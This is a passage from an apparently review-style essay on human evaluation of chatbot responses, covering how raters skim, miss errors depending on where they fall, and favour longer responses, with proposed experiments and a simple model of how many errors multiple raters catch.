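First impressions may also have influenced what people marked. To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. Annotators rated it lower than the other response more than 97% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence of attention. But a person can tell from the first sentence that a response is about the wrong subject. Annotators also reported more factual errors and contradictions in these misplaced responses, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether a response is good and judge the details accordingly.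 An annotator who likes the opening might then trust the rest, much as Duggan and Payne's students answered "true" more often after skimming an article.

People can find most errors under better conditions. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students read the whole input and response in each case, which took about six minutes. In a test on 210 cases, three annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of errors that people catch with the share of their error reports that are correct. The researchers had chosen tasks with clear right and wrong answers, and the annotators had more training than most crowdworkers, so time and careful reading only partly explain the high score.

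### Where in a text people miss errors

If people stop reading early, they should miss more errors near the end. *First Come First Served* (2022) looked for a similar effect in code review, where programmers check proposed changes to a program. Popular review tools list changed files in alphabetical order. In 219,476 sets of changes on GitHub, files near the top of the list received more comments than those further down.

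The researchers then asked 106 participants to review code with two unrelated defects, each in a different file. Two groups saw the files in opposite orders. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. For example, if 60% of people found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. Some participants may have run out of patience, while others may have found the first defect and thought they were done.

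Model judges miss errors in different places. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), one of OpenAI's models was worst at detecting errors in the middle of long responses, while a reward model did best near the end. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models detected errors in financial documents best near the end and worst in the middle. The paper compares this to people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list. But these models receive the whole text, and a person who stops reading early would do worst at the end, so the results are weak evidence about human raters.

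No published experiment seems to have varied the position of an error in a chatbot response and measured how often people notice it. One could work as follows:

1. Take accurate responses of 600 words and write a false sentence for each that contradicts the prompt, so that raters need no outside knowledge to spot it.
2. Insert the sentence around word 60, word 300 or word 540, and show each rater only one version.
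3. Give other raters a true sentence in the same place, to measure how often people report errors that aren't there.
4. Ask raters to choose between this response and another one as usual, without warning them about errors. Only afterwards, with both responses hidden, ask whether they noticed a mistake and what it was.
5. Record which words they uncovered with the mouse.

Raters who stop early should miss the false sentence mostly when it is at word 540, while raters who skim evenly should miss it about equally often in all three places. The mouse records would also show how many raters uncovered the sentence but didn't notice or remember it. With about 170 judgments for each position, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45% in the share of raters who catch the sentence.

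The false sentence should contain an error of meaning, not a typo. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, earlier experiments found that people catch spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, because a spelling mistake is visible within a single word. To catch an error of meaning, they have to connect several words or sentences.

### Why raters prefer longer responses

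Raters often prefer the longer of two responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, people slightly favoured the longer one, but the preference was weaker when the lengths differed by more than 100 words. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to longer responses until the responses became too repetitive.

Raters may prefer longer responses because they contain more useful information, or because raters who don't finish a response assume from its length that the unread part is useful. The longer response isn't always better. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning responses were longer than losing ones but tended to score worse on safety.

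People seem to care about content when the text is short enough to read in full. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, showed 30 people images with pairs of descriptions. Some descriptions added details to a short original, while others said the same thing in more words. When the two kinds were equally long, people preferred the more detailed ones. The descriptions were only a sentence or so long, so nobody had to guess at unread text.

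The evidence from long documents is more mixed. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to write at "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" quality. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time.

To separate length from quality, the researchers had the model write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve lawyers who had already judged the original pairs made 300 comparisons with the new versions. They chose the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter.

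Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was related to length. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage of everything else about the excellent document:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

L is 0.133 and Q is 0.07, so about two thirds of the excellent document's advantage was related to length. The researchers point out that L also includes any useful analysis in the extra words, so it doesn't measure an irrational preference for length.

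The lawyers' speed suggests that many of them didn't read everything. Half of the comparisons took less than 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 457 words at average speed. In about half of the comparisons, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so the last comparison required no new reading and could be quick, but that explains only a third of the comparisons. Some of the documents may have been short, but skimming probably explains many of the other quick decisions.

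The size of the length gap also mattered little. Lawyers preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (at least 962 words). If they had been responding mainly to extra content, a larger gap should have had more effect, although the tasks also differed.

But people may also prefer longer responses when they haven't skimmed. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people rated longer spoken responses higher than shorter ones. A recording is harder to skim than a page, so unless they skipped ahead, they probably weren't guessing about content they had missed.

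*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models on pairs of responses. In some pairs, the longer response added words but no new facts, and in others it was more complete. Several models preferred the padded responses, though they also usually identified the more complete ones. These models receive every word, so a preference for padding can arise without incomplete reading. If people also preferred padded responses, researchers would still need to know whether they had read the padding.

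A better test would use three versions of a response with the same first 300 words. One would end there, another would continue with 300 words of useful information, and the third with 300 words of padding. Raters would compare the short version with one of the long ones while software recorded how far they read. If raters who stopped before word 300 preferred each long version to the short one by the same margin, they would be using length as a sign of unread content. Raters who read to the end would be responding to content if they preferred only the useful version, and to length if they also preferred the padded one.

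### Errors that several raters miss

Adding raters helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose 100 responses each contain one error, equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Each rater reads the first 60% of every response and catches 80% of the errors there. A single rater then catches 48 of the 100.

A second rater who stops at the same point can catch some of the 12 errors that the first one read but overlooked. Neither can catch the 40 errors in the part they didn't read. If n raters notice errors independently, the share that at least one of them catches is

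$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.2^n)$$

If the raters instead each leave out a different 40% of the text, independently of one another, each still has a 48% chance of catching any given error. The share that at least one of them catches is then

$$1 - 0.52^n$$

| Number of raters | Everyone stops at the same point | Unread parts vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 73% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 86% |
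| 5 | just under 60% | 96% |

If all raters stop at the same point, they can't catch more than 60% of the errors, however many raters there are. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, since they stop at different points but tend to skip the end more than the beginning. If half of them read 40% of each response and the other half read 80%, two raters picked at random would catch 64% of the errors on average, and no number of raters would catch more than 80%.

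Agreement between raters is a poor test of whether skimming does harm. Two raters who stop at the same point both catch or both miss a given error 81% of the time, compared with 50% for two raters whose unread parts vary independently. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated over these errors, would be 0.62 for the first pair and about 0 for the second, although the second pair catches more errors between them. The same limitation applies to PreferRead, where de Langis and colleagues found almost the same coverage whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

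The benefit of different reading patterns also depends on how researchers combine the judgments. If they count an error only when at least two of three raters report it, raters who skip parts independently of one another catch 47% of the errors, slightly fewer than one rater alone. Raters who all stop at the same point catch 54%. A majority vote removes false alarms, but it also removes errors that only one person read far enough to find. Researchers could instead collect every reported error and have someone check each one.

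People running an evaluation could ask raters to concentrate on different parts of a response. If one rater reads the first 60% and another reads the last 60%, together they catch 83% of the errors, assuming the second rater can understand the ending without having read the beginning.
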